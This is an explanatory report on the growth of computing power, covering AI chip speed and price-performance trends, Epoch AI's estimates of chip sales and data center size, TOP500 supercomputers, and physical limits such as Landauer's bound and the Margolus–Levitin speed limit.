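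Numerical precision can't be reduced much further. Only two halvings separate four bits from one bit, which can represent just two values. If each halving doubled speed, both would add up to less than three years of growth at the recent 16-bit rate. Most models would probably lose accuracy long before reaching one bit.

Lower precision also affects Del Sozzo and colleagues' own trends, though less. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. The switch to 16-bit speeds contributed about one of the series' 13 doublings. For recent chips, the 32-bit series uses the speed of tensor cores working in a format called TF32, which keeps only about three decimal digits. Part of the growth in the 32-bit series therefore comes from lower precision.

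Growth from larger chips is also limited. Chipmakers print circuits through a mask that covers a limited area, and Nvidia's largest chips had grown close to that limit. With the Blackwell generation of 2024, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU. Chipmakers can add more pieces, but each adds to the cost, so this raises speed per "chip" much more than speed per dollar. Smaller pieces do reduce the cost of defects, because each defect ruins less silicon.

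Chips have also become faster by using more power. The fastest chip of 2007 was rated at 171 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 1,100 watts for the B300 of 2025, based on the specifications of a larger system, while Epoch AI lists 1,400. The 16-bit speed of the fastest chips doubled every 1.32 years, but their speed per watt doubled only every 1.57 years. Koomey and colleagues found the same 1.57-year doubling time for energy efficiency from 1946 to 2009. The match is a coincidence and doesn't show that the old trend has returned for computing in general, because the GPU figure covers only peak low-precision arithmetic and includes the one-off switch to 16 bits.

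Specialisation is harder to classify. Designers can keep enlarging the grids that tensor cores multiply if finer manufacturing supplies the transistors, but they can move chip area from 64-bit units to tensor cores only until the 64-bit area runs out. Finer manufacturing is the one source of improvement that engineers have repeated for decades, and for CPUs it now delivers transistors more slowly than Moore's law requires.

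### What buyers got for their money

A chip's launch price shows how much performance a design offered for the money, but buyers may mostly purchase older or more expensive models. Epoch AI therefore divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. This measure of price-performance grew 49% a year, with a 90% confidence range of 36% to 66%.

From early 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose only about 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100 and its close relative, the H200. It nearly doubled in 2025 as spending shifted to two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. In Epoch AI's data, these chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. The series thus contains only one full change of chip generation. The confidence range reflects scatter among the 12 quarters and gives little indication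 of how large the next jump will be or when it will come.

Some of the burst may also come from lower precision, a kind of gain that runs out. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher. But the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit arithmetic, so its bit-weighted score is about 1.55 times as high in 4-bit. That probably explains why the GB300, which uses the same generation of silicon, has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar in this series, while the B300 has only about 1.5 times in 8-bit arithmetic. Counting the GB300 at 1.5 times would lower the average for the last quarter of 2025 by about a fifth.

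The mix of sellers also affects average performance per dollar. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If spending shifts towards companies' own chips, or if Nvidia accepts lower margins, measured performance per dollar will rise even if the technology doesn't improve. Export controls lowered the average, because the H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for 10% of spending in late 2024.

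### Supercomputers as a check

The TOP500 list provides a check on whole systems. Twice a year, it ranks the world's fastest publicly reported supercomputers by measured speed rather than by their specification sheets. The test, High Performance Linpack, has each machine solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, so low precision does not inflate the result.

The speed of the top supercomputer on the TOP500 list grew about 7,800-fold between November 2006 and November 2026, doubling about every year and a half. Blue Gene/L led in 2006 with 0.28 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). LineShine, a Chinese machine, led in 2026 with 2,198 petaflop/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

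Very little of the increase came from faster clocks. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, 105 times as many as Blue Gene/L had. They run at 1.55 gigahertz, 2.2 times Blue Gene/L's 0.7 gigahertz, and each completes about 34 times as many operations per clock cycle. Multiplying these three factors gives the total increase. The gains in core count and operations per cycle both come from doing more work in parallel.

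The record has risen more slowly in recent years. The American machine Frontier reached 1.1 exaflop/s (1,100 petaflop/s) in June 2022, and LineShine took the lead four years later with twice that speed. Growth has been even slower further down the list. The slowest machine on it ran at 2.13 petaflop/s in June 2024, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). By November 2026 the slowest ran at 2.857 petaflop/s, an increase of about 13% a year, according to figures in the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026).

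The combined speed of all 500 machines rose 31%, from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 to 19.57 a year later. LineShine's speed equals almost half of the increase. In the last six months of that period, the total grew only 4.4% and 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993.

None of this shows that chips have stopped improving. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries to AI data centers, which are absorbing the hardware. The owners of these centers have little reason to run a 64-bit test for a public ranking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, reports that the list is losing relevance as private clusters grow. The TOP500 now records what governments and universities buy for science and misses much of the growth in the world's total computing power.

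The June 2026 TOP500 list confirms two features of the chip data. First, specialisation has spread well beyond AI companies. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that 276 of the 500 machines used accelerators such as GPUs, up from 255 six months earlier, though the top-ranked machine, LineShine, uses only CPUs. Second, peak speed is a fair guide to measured speed on the Linpack test, where LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*.

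LineShine is much slower on a test that depends mainly on fetching data. It leads the ranking for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, a benchmark closer than Linpack to many scientific simulations, but reaches only 22 petaflop/s, or 1% of its Linpack speed.

### Why estimates of the slowdown differ

Clock speeds have been nearly flat since the mid-2000s, and growth in transistors per CPU has slowed. Low-precision GPU speed shows no comparable slowdown, but estimates of its growth vary widely. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62% a year for 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's earlier work found 36%, which corresponds to Rahman's doubling time of 2.3 years. The economist Martin Baily and colleagues found only 23% a year for 32-bit speed.

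Del Sozzo and colleagues trace these gaps to what each study counted. Epoch AI included 170 devices, many of them seldom used, from several makers and fitted separate trends to ordinary cores and tensor cores. Baily and colleagues mixed laptop and gaming chips with datacenter chips and left out tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined ordinary and tensor cores into one series because a chip has limited space for both.

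Joining the trends for the two kinds of core better describes what AI companies gained. It is a riskier basis for a forecast, because the joined trend includes the one-time jump from the introduction of tensor cores. Separate trends leave out that jump, so their lower rate is probably safer for extrapolation.

The studies agree more closely on growth in speed per dollar. For 32-bit calculations, Del Sozzo and colleagues found 31% a year and Epoch AI found 30%, though the 16-bit figures were 41% and 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues had no prices for about a third of their chips, and large customers often negotiate private discounts.

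Price-performance is improving more slowly than in the best years of the personal computer. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing halved about every year between 1985 and 2006. Epoch AI estimates that it now halves every 1.7 years for AI chips, which is within the range Nordhaus found for 1945 to 1975. The comparison favors recent chips, because Epoch AI used peak speeds from specification sheets, while Nordhaus relied largely on timed programs for the later decades of his record.

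## How much computing power the world has installed

Better chips add to the world's computing power only if people buy them, so measuring installed capacity means counting machines. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López counted computers of almost every kind for the years 1986 to 2007, and Epoch AI has estimated sales of specialised AI chips from 2022 onward, but neither covers 2008 to 2021.

### Computers of every kind, 1986 to 2007

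In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007. This capacity had grown 58% a year since 1986. They used about 300 sources on computing to estimate how many devices of each kind existed and how fast each kind ran. "General-purpose" here means that the user decides what the machine does, so the estimate includes PCs, servers, game consoles, phones and pocket calculators.

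A year later, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity*, raised their estimate of the growth rate to 61% a year. Over 21 years, the higher rate compounds to about 1.5 times as much capacity. They also described chips that do one job inside another device, such as microcontrollers in microwave ovens, signal processors in modems and GPUs that draw images on a screen. The capacity of these chips grew 86% a year. The table gives the total for both groups.

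| Year | Instructions per second | Yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 7.3 × 10¹⁴ | – |
| 1993 | 2.25 × 10¹⁶ | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 87% |
| 2007 | 1.96 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Growth sped up partly because single-purpose chips, the faster-growing group, came to provide almost all of the computing power. General-purpose computers provided 41% of the total in 1986 and 3% in 2007, by which time GPUs provided most of the rest. But if each group had grown at a constant rate, this shift would have raised total growth only from about 76% to 85% a year, so growth in at least one group must have sped up. The totals are too low because Hilbert and López counted only three of the many kinds of single-purpose chip.

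Very little of the general-purpose capacity in 2007 was in data centers. PCs had 66% of it, game consoles 25%, phones 6%, servers and mainframes 3%, and supercomputers 0.03%, according to Naik's (2014) research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

These growth rates are hard to reconcile with the price records. Nordhaus's figures imply that speed per dollar nearly doubled every year between 1985 and 2006. If general-purpose capacity grew only 61% a year, spending on computers must have fallen by almost a fifth every year, which is absurd given that PCs were spreading around the world. The likely reason for the mismatch is that Nordhaus relied largely on timed programs for this period, while Hilbert and López counted instructions, so the two growth rates can't be sensibly divided to estimate spending.

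Later updates to Hilbert and López's inventory cover storage and telecommunication but not computing.

### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Chipmakers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers estimate the numbers, in most cases from revenue:

**H100-equivalents = (revenue / average price) × (chip's 8-bit speed / H100's 8-bit speed)**

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's share by an average price taken from press reports and analysts to estimate how many were sold. For the third quarter of 2025, the estimate was about 541,000 B300s. Each has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents. An A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, counts as about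 a third of an H100.

Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more steps, because Google designs them for its own use and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that 65% to 70% came from custom processors. After subtracting about $1 billion that Meta paid, Epoch AI attributed $7 billion to $7.5 billion to Google. It estimated the price of each chip from the cost of its silicon, memory and packaging plus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v6e, for example, costs Broadcom an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 to produce, and Google pays about $4,100 for it.

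Company disclosures provide two checks on this approach. Nvidia's chief executive said that by October 2025 the company had sold four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI first published an estimate of 2.5 million chips, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. That overestimate came to only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total at the time.

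In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative AI chip sales at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At full power, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, and the data centers around them would need roughly as much again. Epoch AI later raised the total to 20.2 million through the end of 2025, probably because the January count was missing most of the last quarter. Since 2022, 72% of AI chip capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records.

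An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so 20.2 million of them could perform 4 × 10²², about 200 times Hilbert and López's total for all devices in 2007. The ratio gives only a sense of scale, because an 8-bit multiplication is not equivalent to an instruction on an old PC.

### Slower growth after 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips sold per quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 it reported that this growth had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two estimates are compatible because the longer period includes 2023.

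Nvidia's sales show the change most clearly because Nvidia has the longest consistent data series. The table adds up Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for all Nvidia chip models.

| Third quarter of | Nvidia sales (thousand H100-equivalents) | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74 | – |
| 2023 | 343 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 832 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 2,373 | 2.9-fold |

Quarterly sales by all the chipmakers in the count rose from 0.9 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, so the fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold annual growth does not mark the start of a plateau. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold growth is about half as fast as sixfold growth, and a logistic curve slows to half its initial growth rate when it reaches half its ceiling. If sales had been following such a curve, they could at most have doubled from their early 2024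 level.

The end of a one-time surge explains the drop much better. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023, just as Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume, and companies rushed to buy it. Before the rush, Nvidia's sales of AI capacity had risen only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. Growth of 2.5-fold a year also looks normal over a longer period. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 2.5-fold a year. This is only rough evidence, because the dataset covers just 10% to 20% of the world's AI capacity and tracks the largest systems rather than total sales.

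It is less clear whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some signs that it has, but they were not statistically significant, and sales may have dipped between chip generations. The Nvidia figures fit this explanation, with growth of 2.4-fold in the H100's second year and 2.9-fold once Blackwell arrived, but one cycle is weak evidence. Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its financial quarter in July 2026. Sales of Google's TPU chips can also be uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU capacity in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it delivered 65% more chips and the average chip was more powerful.

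Sales figures for Rubin's first few quarters should help show whether the slowdown is temporary or lasting. If growth is still below 2.5-fold once Rubin is selling in large numbers, the gap between chip generations will no longer explain the slowdown.

Growth in the world's stock of AI chips slows some time after growth in sales does. The stock tripled in 2025 to 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 13.5 million of which were added that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, the stock will reach about 54 million, or 2.7 times its size a year earlier. If sales grow at the same rate in 2027, the stock will grow 2.6-fold that year.

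### How much of the growth is spending

New capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grew 1.49-fold, which implies that spending grew about 1.7-fold a year. Spending growth could have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold, counting only the uncertainty in price-performance.

The two trends cover different periods and use different measures of performance. The price-performance series includes 2023, when it was almost flat, so a series starting in 2024 would probably show faster improvement, leaving less of the growth to be explained by spending. But H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit performance, which the price-performance series does not use, and Blackwell's gain per dollar was smaller by that measure. Using 8-bit performance for both would leave more of the growth to be explained by spending.

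The choice of measure probably also explains why estimates for 2025 differ. Multiplying growth in spending by growth in price-performance for that year implies that new capacity more than tripled, while Epoch AI found 2.7-fold growth in H100-equivalents. In all these estimates, spending accounts for a large part of the growth, so the trend depends on how long buyers can keep spending more.

### The largest single site

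Companies are also putting more computing power in one place. In August 2024 the largest AI data center, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus held the record with 760,000. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten records up to that point and found that the record doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. As of November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had expected to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July.

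The record for power available to computing equipment has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity can grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Comparing the two growth rates implies that computing per watt at the record sites improved about 1.4-fold a year.

The trend is uncertain because it is based on only ten data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the size and opening date of each site within plausible errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. This range includes 2.5-fold, the growth rate of chip sales, so the largest site may not be growing faster than chip sales.

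The record for the largest site is also likely to stand for a while. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Three large sites are then due within a few months, ending with Meta's Hyperion, at 3.7 million H100-equivalents, in January 2028. The fitted trend reaches roughly 5 million by then, though 3.7 million is well within its margin of error. A year without a new record would be weak evidence about the world total, which can keep rising as companies fill smaller sites.

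### Capacity for running AI agents

Capacity for running AI agents, as measured by the Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI introduced the index in November 2026 to compare chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. The two growth figures imply that a unit of 8-bit capacity could, on average, do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

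Part of the reason may be that most Blackwell chips come in racks that link 72 of them closely together. Such gains can come in a burst when designers remove a bottleneck, so one year of data is too little to tell whether agent capacity will keep growing faster than rated speed. It is enough to show that growth in rated speed can slow while the hardware's capacity for useful work keeps growing quickly. Useful work could also grow more slowly than rated speed, because memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the longer run.

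### Idle, retired and uncounted machines

Epoch AI aims to count chips on delivery, so its count includes some that are not yet running. If chips take three months to start work and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, running capacity is about 20% below the count. With a six-month delay, it is 37% below. A constant delay doesn't change the growth rate, but if the delay got longer, running capacity would grow more slowly even if sales stayed on trend.

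Epoch AI's data on individual sites do not yet show how many chips are idle. At the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, about a quarter of all those sold through 2025. The rest include uninstalled chips and working chips at sites it had not mapped. By September, its data covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI capacity.

Retired chips affect the total much less for now. AI chips probably last three to six years, and all those sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of them, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower.

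The count also leaves out some AI chips, including Microsoft's and Meta's own designs and those of smaller firms such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these are probably less than 10% of the world's AI capacity. Epoch AI also excludes gaming GPUs, PCs and phones, arguing that they add little AI capacity. Nvidia's data center business alone took in about $200 billion in 2025, a quarter of the world's semiconductor revenue, and AI chips are far better suited to AI work than ordinary processors.

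That argument is reasonable for AI but doesn't establish how much computing power of all kinds the world has. Revenue is a poor guide to capacity, and in 2007 most of the world's capacity was in graphics chips inside other machines. Total capacity is probably growing more slowly than the capacity of AI chips alone. If AI chips made up half of the total and their capacity grew 2.5-fold in a year while everything else grew 1.3-fold, the total would grow 1.9-fold.

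## What physics allows

Past growth is little help in predicting where computing power will level off, but physics sets several definite limits, some close and others very far away. Volkan Gurses compared today's machines with these limits in MIT Technology Review in October 2026. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), today's chips use less than a million times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, while their speed is roughly 35 orders of magnitude below the theoretical maximum. The nearest limit applies only to the way chips are made now.

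### Chips of the present kind

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology in which electric charge on transistors and wires represents 0 or 1. Most of the energy they use goes to switching transistors, charging the wires between them, and leakage. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how small these losses could become.

They found that leakage would probably be negligible. In the early 2000s the chip industry's own roadmap projected that leakage would overtake switching by the end of the decade. Chipmakers then adopted FinFETs, transistors shaped like a raised fin, which leak far less, and a 2014 study put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy use. That leaves two terms:

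**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

Ho and colleagues considered 4-bit operations, because low precision needs the least energy. A 4-bit multiplier contains about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch in each operation, so the researchers took 30 switches as the minimum. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000. They assumed each switch charges one wire.

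| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Switches and wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Average wire length (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The worst case for capacitance is today's value, which has hardly changed since 2007. Wire energy depends on the square of the voltage, so the voltage range in the table changes it 36-fold. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its current would then differ only about fourfold between on and off, which is too little for reliable circuits. In studies of real circuits, energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts.

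With the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

They compared this limit with Nvidia's H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. A simple multiplier needs 16 times as many gates for 16-bit numbers as for 4-bit numbers, so they divided the limit by 16 to convert it to 16-bit operations. The result is 207 times the H100's efficiency. Allowing for a factor of five either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times.

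Nvidia's B300, part of the newest generation it was selling in volume in mid-2026, is not much closer to the limit. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.1 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so the limit is still about 400 times higher. This gap is larger than the H100's because the two comparisons use different precisions. Ho and colleagues assumed that cutting precision from 16 bits to four reduces energy use by a factor of 16, but real chips save much less. In 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is only 1.25 times as efficient as the H100, so most of the recent gain has come from lower precision.

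A limit on efficiency also limits speed, because chips have to get rid of their heat. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from 8 square centimetres of silicon. If cooling stays the same, a chip of a given size can become faster only by doing more operations per joule. Stacking circuits in layers makes cooling harder, since each layer adds heat but little surface to cool.

Energy efficiency also limits how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100, which sold for about $30,000 in 2023, uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chips became free, the same work would cost about 11 times less. If efficiency also improved 207-fold, it would cost about 2,300 times less. With constant electricity prices, computation per dollar could not improve further without a different technology.

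### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Landauer's bound, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, applies to any technology that erases information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was before. Two possible states become one, which lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At temperature T, that requires heat of at least

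**E = kT ln 2**

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT rather than kT ln 2, but the difference is far smaller than their other uncertainties. Experimenters confirmed the principle behind this limit, known as Landauer's principle, in 2012.

Switching a logic gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collected. An energy of 10⁻¹⁵ joules, towards the lower end of that range, is about 350,000 times Landauer's bound, which is consistent with Gurses's figure of less than six orders of magnitude.

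Ordinary switches can't reach the bound because heat makes them unreliable. An energy barrier keeps a bit in its state, and the chance that random thermal motion carries the bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). For a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview with a supercomputer researcher, gives the energy needed as 40 to 100 kT, depending on how reliable the switch has to be.

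How high the energy barrier must be depends on how many times the chip's transistors switch. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches per second. It would make about 60 errors per second with a barrier of 40 kT, and one error every three months with 60 kT. Reliable switching therefore takes only 60 to 150 times as much energy as Landauer's bound, though wires can use much more. DeBenedictis estimated that the most advanced chips on the industry's roadmap in 2014 would still use about 50,000 kT per operation, including wires of typical length.

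Cooling a computer lowers Landauer's bound, but the refrigerator uses energy too. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at −269°C, or about 4 kelvin. The bound is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a warm room, which cancels the advantage. Superconducting circuits can still use less energy than today's chips, which operate far above the bound.

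### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing provides a way around the bound, because Landauer's argument covers only operations that lose information. AND loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0, but NOT loses none because its input can be worked out from its output. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely with operations that lose no information.

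Lloyd gives the Toffoli gate as an example of such an operation in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate keeps both inputs, so it erases nothing. A computer made of such gates could in principle recover the energy it uses in each step, with no fixed minimum loss per operation.

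The price is speed. Connecting a wire or transistor of capacitance C directly to a supply at voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat, whatever the resistance. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is only CV/t. The heat is the current squared times the resistance R times t:

**heat = CV² × (RC/t)**

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the circuit would naturally take to charge. Making each step ten times slower then cuts the heat per operation tenfold. Each circuit also performs a tenth as many operations per second, so its power falls 100-fold. The same total power could therefore run 100 times as many circuits, which together would do ten times as much work.

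That trade increases speed per watt tenfold but reduces speed per dollar of hardware tenfold. It makes little sense while hardware costs ten times as much as electricity, as Ho and colleagues estimate it did for the H100, but it would become attractive if chips became very cheap. Leakage limits how far designers can slow each step, because current leaks throughout the step. A reversible computer also needs extra memory to store intermediate results, or extra time to undo them by running the calculation backwards.

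*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives another reason to doubt reversible computing. Conventional chips use 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the amplifiers along them. These only carry bits, so they already lose no information, and replacing the logic gates with reversible ones would not save that energy. Markov noted that superconducting reversible circuits had run below Landauer's bound at 4 kelvin, but they did not seem to work at large sizes. Reversible computing therefore shows that Landauer's bound is not absolute, but it gives no reason to expect efficiency to pass the bound on schedule.

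### The limits on speed

Quantum mechanics limits the speed of any computer, even one that gives off no heat. A system completes a step when it reaches a state that a measurement can distinguish with certainty from the previous one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that each step takes a minimum time, which depends on the system's average energy E above its lowest possible level.

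Any quantum state is a mixture of parts with definite energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by Planck's constant h. The overlap between the state at time t and the starting state is a number S with a real and an imaginary part. It begins at 1 and has to reach 0 before the states are fully distinguishable. Margolus and Levitin used an inequality between sines and cosines to show that

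**Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S**

When S is 0, both its parts are 0, and the inequality becomes

**t ≥ h/4E**

For a system that moves through a long sequence of different states, the minimum time per step is twice as long as for a single change of state. One extra joule of energy can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

An older bound on speed depended on the spread of the system's energy rather than its average. Because the spread can be arbitrarily large, that bound allowed unlimited speed at a fixed average energy. Margolus and Levitin ruled this out with a bound that depends on the average energy. A system can reach both bounds exactly if its energy spread equals its average energy, according to *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (Levitin and Toffoli, 2009).

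Lloyd applied the Margolus–Levitin bound to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass served as energy for computing, the laptop would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules (from E = mc²) and could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing that energy among more processors would not raise the total, because each would run more slowly.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. It is usually given as mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd notes that critics faulted the derivation because it misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, a problem the Margolus–Levitin proof doesn't have.

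The ultimate laptop would be extremely hard to build. Its matter would have to become radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors could require 4 × 10²⁶ watts to flow through it, about the total output of the Sun. For ordinary matter, Lloyd estimates a lower maximum of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, with each atomic nucleus storing one bit and the forces between nuclei and electrons determining the speed of operations.

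Heat would stop an ordinary computer from getting faster long before it reached either speed limit. A machine that uses one kilowatt can erase at most 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second at room temperature, which is 27 orders of magnitude below the ultimate laptop's speed. The speed limits would matter only to computers that were almost perfectly reversible or had astronomical amounts of power.

### The limits on storage

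The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived the most general limit on storage in 1981, from the physics of black holes. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it, and the hole's entropy has to grow by at least as much or total entropy would fall. But the growth depends on the object's energy and size, so these also limit how much information the object could have held. For a sphere of radius R that contains energy E, the maximum number of bits is

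**I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)**

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits by this formula.

That figure is far too high for a laptop, because only a black hole reaches the bound. A black hole with a mass of one kilogram would be much smaller than an atomic nucleus, and by the same formula, it could store only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd therefore calculated separately that a litre of radiation with the energy of one kilogram could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits. A kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit per atom would hold about 10²⁵ bits.

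Storing so much data would be useful only if a computer could access it. At a trillion bits per second, reading 10²³ bits one after another would take more than 3,000 years.

### Headroom in years

The table converts the room left below each limit into years, using a doubling time of two years throughout. Actual doubling times for energy efficiency include 1.57 years for low-precision arithmetic on Nvidia's fastest GPUs and the 2.7 years that Ho and colleagues cite for computers since 2000.

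| Limit | Quantity | Headroom | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, central estimate | Operations per joule | 200 to 400 | 15 to 17 |
| CMOS, one standard deviation either side of 207 | Operations per joule | 40 to 1,000 | 11 to 20 |
| Reliable switching at 40–100 kT | Switches per joule | 2,400 to 6,000 | 22 to 25 |
| Landauer's bound | Bits erased per joule | 350,000 | 37 |
| One bit per atom | Bits per kilogram | 10¹² | 80 |
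| Ultimate laptop's memory | Bits per kilogram | 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| Ordinary matter | Operations per second per kilogram | 10²⁴ | 160 |
| Ultimate laptop's speed | Operations per second per kilogram | 10³⁵ | 230 |

The switching and Landauer rows start from one femtojoule per switch, and the storage rows from a one-kilogram laptop with a terabyte of storage. The last two rows start from Gurses's gap of 35 orders of magnitude. In both, a FLOP counts as one elementary operation, though it actually takes many. Counting 1,000 per FLOP would remove three orders of magnitude and 20 years from each of these two rows.

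Only the energy limits matter much for forecasts about this century. A doubling every two years until 2100 would increase speed per kilogram by about 11 orders of magnitude, which would still be 24 orders of magnitude short of the ultimate laptop. Reaching it by 2100 would require a doubling every seven and a half months for 74 years. The limit is also per kilogram, so people could still increase total computing power by building more machines.

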